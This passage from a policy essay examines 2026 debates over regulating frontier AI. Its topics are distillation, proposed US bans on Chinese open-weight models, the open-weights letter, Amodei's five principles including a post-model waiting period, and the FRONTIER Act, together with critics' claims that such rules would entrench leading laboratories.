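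City AM describes the sharing as a way to protect the companies' commercial edge against cheaper Chinese rivals. That makes it more like a cartel's defence against outsiders than anything the laboratories have agreed about pace, although sharing information does not by itself make a cartel, since banks warn each other about fraud without forming one. The danger would be greater if the laboratories jointly decided which customers to refuse. A start-up with a cheap competing product might then lose access to all three because they suspected it of distilling.

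A law against distillation that spares legitimate uses is also difficult to write. Developers routinely train small models on the outputs of their own larger ones. The signatories of the July letter wanted narrow legal remedies for unlawful copying, and Amodei agreed on this.

### The attempt to keep out Chinese models

In July 2026 the Trump administration considered keeping Chinese open-weight models out of the American market. Moonshot had just unveiled Kimi K3, and Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing the New York Times, senior officials debated sanctions, a trade blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. The officials included Treasury Secretary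 Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles.

Parts of the government had discussed such measures since 2025. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models* describes one idea, an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for failures. A formal ban might not be necessary. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* quotes Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, who wrote that officials could create just enough regulatory risk that "every regulated enterprise backs off".

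On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published the letter defending open-weight models. They argued that these models lower costs, strengthen competition and give customers more control, and that defenders need AI as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face had just given an example of this need, saying it had to use a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because closed models restrict work on hacking, as reported in AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026).

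The signatories had commercial reasons too. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that none of the first group sold access to a closed frontier model. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, but not Anthropic. thezvi takes the late signatures as a sign that the letter committed its signatories to very little.

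Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on American businesses using Chinese models to protect its own business. Amodei replied that the company had never advocated one. He wrote that a ban would not stop criminals from using the models and would do nothing about his main fear, that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI. He agreed with the letter that open weights increase competition, but disputed that they necessarily help defenders more than attackers. In biology, an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a vaccine campaign would take years.

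According to the New York Times, OpenAI and Anthropic had nevertheless pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. This doesn't contradict Amodei if Anthropic wanted only the restrictions it supports publicly, on chips and distillation. The administration then backed off and focused on making American open models more competitive. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, had quoted Chinese experts who predicted that restrictions would not halt China's progress.

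A ban would have reduced American demand for the outsiders' models without stopping anyone from developing them. It might still have made a slowdown easier for the leaders, since they can charge more for a new model until a cheap substitute arrives. But American customers would have paid the higher prices, and the leaders could have kept the money without slowing down.

### A law that binds everyone

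By autumn, Amodei wanted a law. He compared AI with aviation and medicine in NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026), arguing that one company that breaks with the others can endanger the public even if the rest are careful. A law would bind a domestic maverick, even one that would not agree to voluntary restraint.

His second essay sets out five principles for companies at or near the frontier, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises:

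- Companies would assess risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they release it, and would disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency or licensed third parties would test and audit models, and the authorities could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators would have access close to that of an employee.
- A company would wait about 60–90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. An agency could extend the wait.
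- Models above certain levels of capability would have to meet matching safety standards, or the authorities could stop their training or use.

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which limits the speed of a nuclear reaction (quoted in Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*). Waiting slows development because the laboratory works at the old speed until the wait is over. Suppose that the new model's successor would take nine months to develop with the old model's help, and that the new model makes research *s* times as fast. A wait of *w* months then adds *w*(1 − 1/*s*) months to the successor's development.

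| Speed of research with the new model | Months to the next model without a wait | Months with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 7.2 | 7.8 |
| Twice as fast | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| 10 times as fast | 0.9 | 3.6 |

A laboratory that followed the rule would lose little progress while AI speeds up research only slightly, but much more once AI does most of the research. An outsider's advantage from ignoring the rule would grow in the same way. With a tenfold speed-up, it could build four models while a company that waited built one. Chinese developers have less computing power, so their speed-up would probably be smaller, but a law limited to American companies would still become hardest to sustain when the danger it addresses is greatest. Amodei therefore pairs such a law with chip controls.

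The main safety bill in Congress would require less. The Republican Jay Obernolte, the Democrat Lori Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it would require developers of the most capable models to publish plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent review. Under the June draft it was based on, companies with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months or face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). thezvi notes that the bill also contains an emergency power to shut models down, but it has no routine limit on the pace of development.

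| Measure | Routine limit on pace? | Treatment of open-weight developers | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's principles | Yes | Covered at or near the frontier | Proposal |
| FRONTIER Act | No | Duties depend on the developer's size | Under revision in the House |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No | Effectively exempt | Introduced in July, not law |
| California's SB 53 | No | Covered above $500 million in revenue | State law |

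Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. Lau and colleagues report that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without him. Her version would add disclosure and audits for AI that helps build new models. It would override only weaker state laws, whereas the original would have replaced California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety practices. Amodei also wants states to stay free to go further in most areas. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so any serious attempt at a law will probably be made by the Congress that meets in January.

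### Whom would the rules protect?

David Sacks argued during the July dispute that the largest closed AI companies already dominated the revenue from AI models and now wanted the government to remove their open competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objected similarly to Amodei's second essay, saying that if rules target companies that can afford large legal teams, those companies will write the rules and shut others out. According to Lawfare, start-ups also dispute that the $500 million threshold in state laws protects them.

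If a law required audits and evaluators that cost every covered company $50 million a year, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 10% of it on them, while Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue. Exempting smaller companies would remove the burden until they grew, then impose it all at once. A charge that rose with revenue would be fairer, but it would give the largest laboratories more reason to oppose the law.

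The waiting period is harder to explain as protection for incumbents. It applies to companies that have just built a much more capable model, so a follower without such a model would not have to wait.

thezvi's reply to the charge of "killing open source" is that no law can let anyone publish any model and also prevent catastrophic misuse. He complains that opponents use the same phrase even for bills that restrict closed laboratories and leave open models alone. This is a good answer to people who reject every rule, but it doesn't tell a legislator where to set the threshold. If it is too low, it would stop harmless models, and the leaders would gain customers without making anyone safer.

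Le Pogam also objects that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but ignores the officials who would have the power to stop it. IFP shares some of this concern, since one of its criteria for new policies is that they should not create a regulator likely to be misused. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the FRONTIER Act, explains that under the bill competing organisations would verify safety, and the government could revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable. That spreads the power more widely, but if developers choose and pay their own verifiers, as they would have chosen auditors under the June draft, lenient verifiers may win more business.

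Other critics think Amodei's rules would restrain the leaders too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A ban would address the suspicion of a cartel better than any exemption does, because it would give the leading laboratories no privilege in the forbidden work. But it would need foreign developers' cooperation even more than a slowdown would, because a country that obeyed it indefinitely would eventually lose any lead it had.
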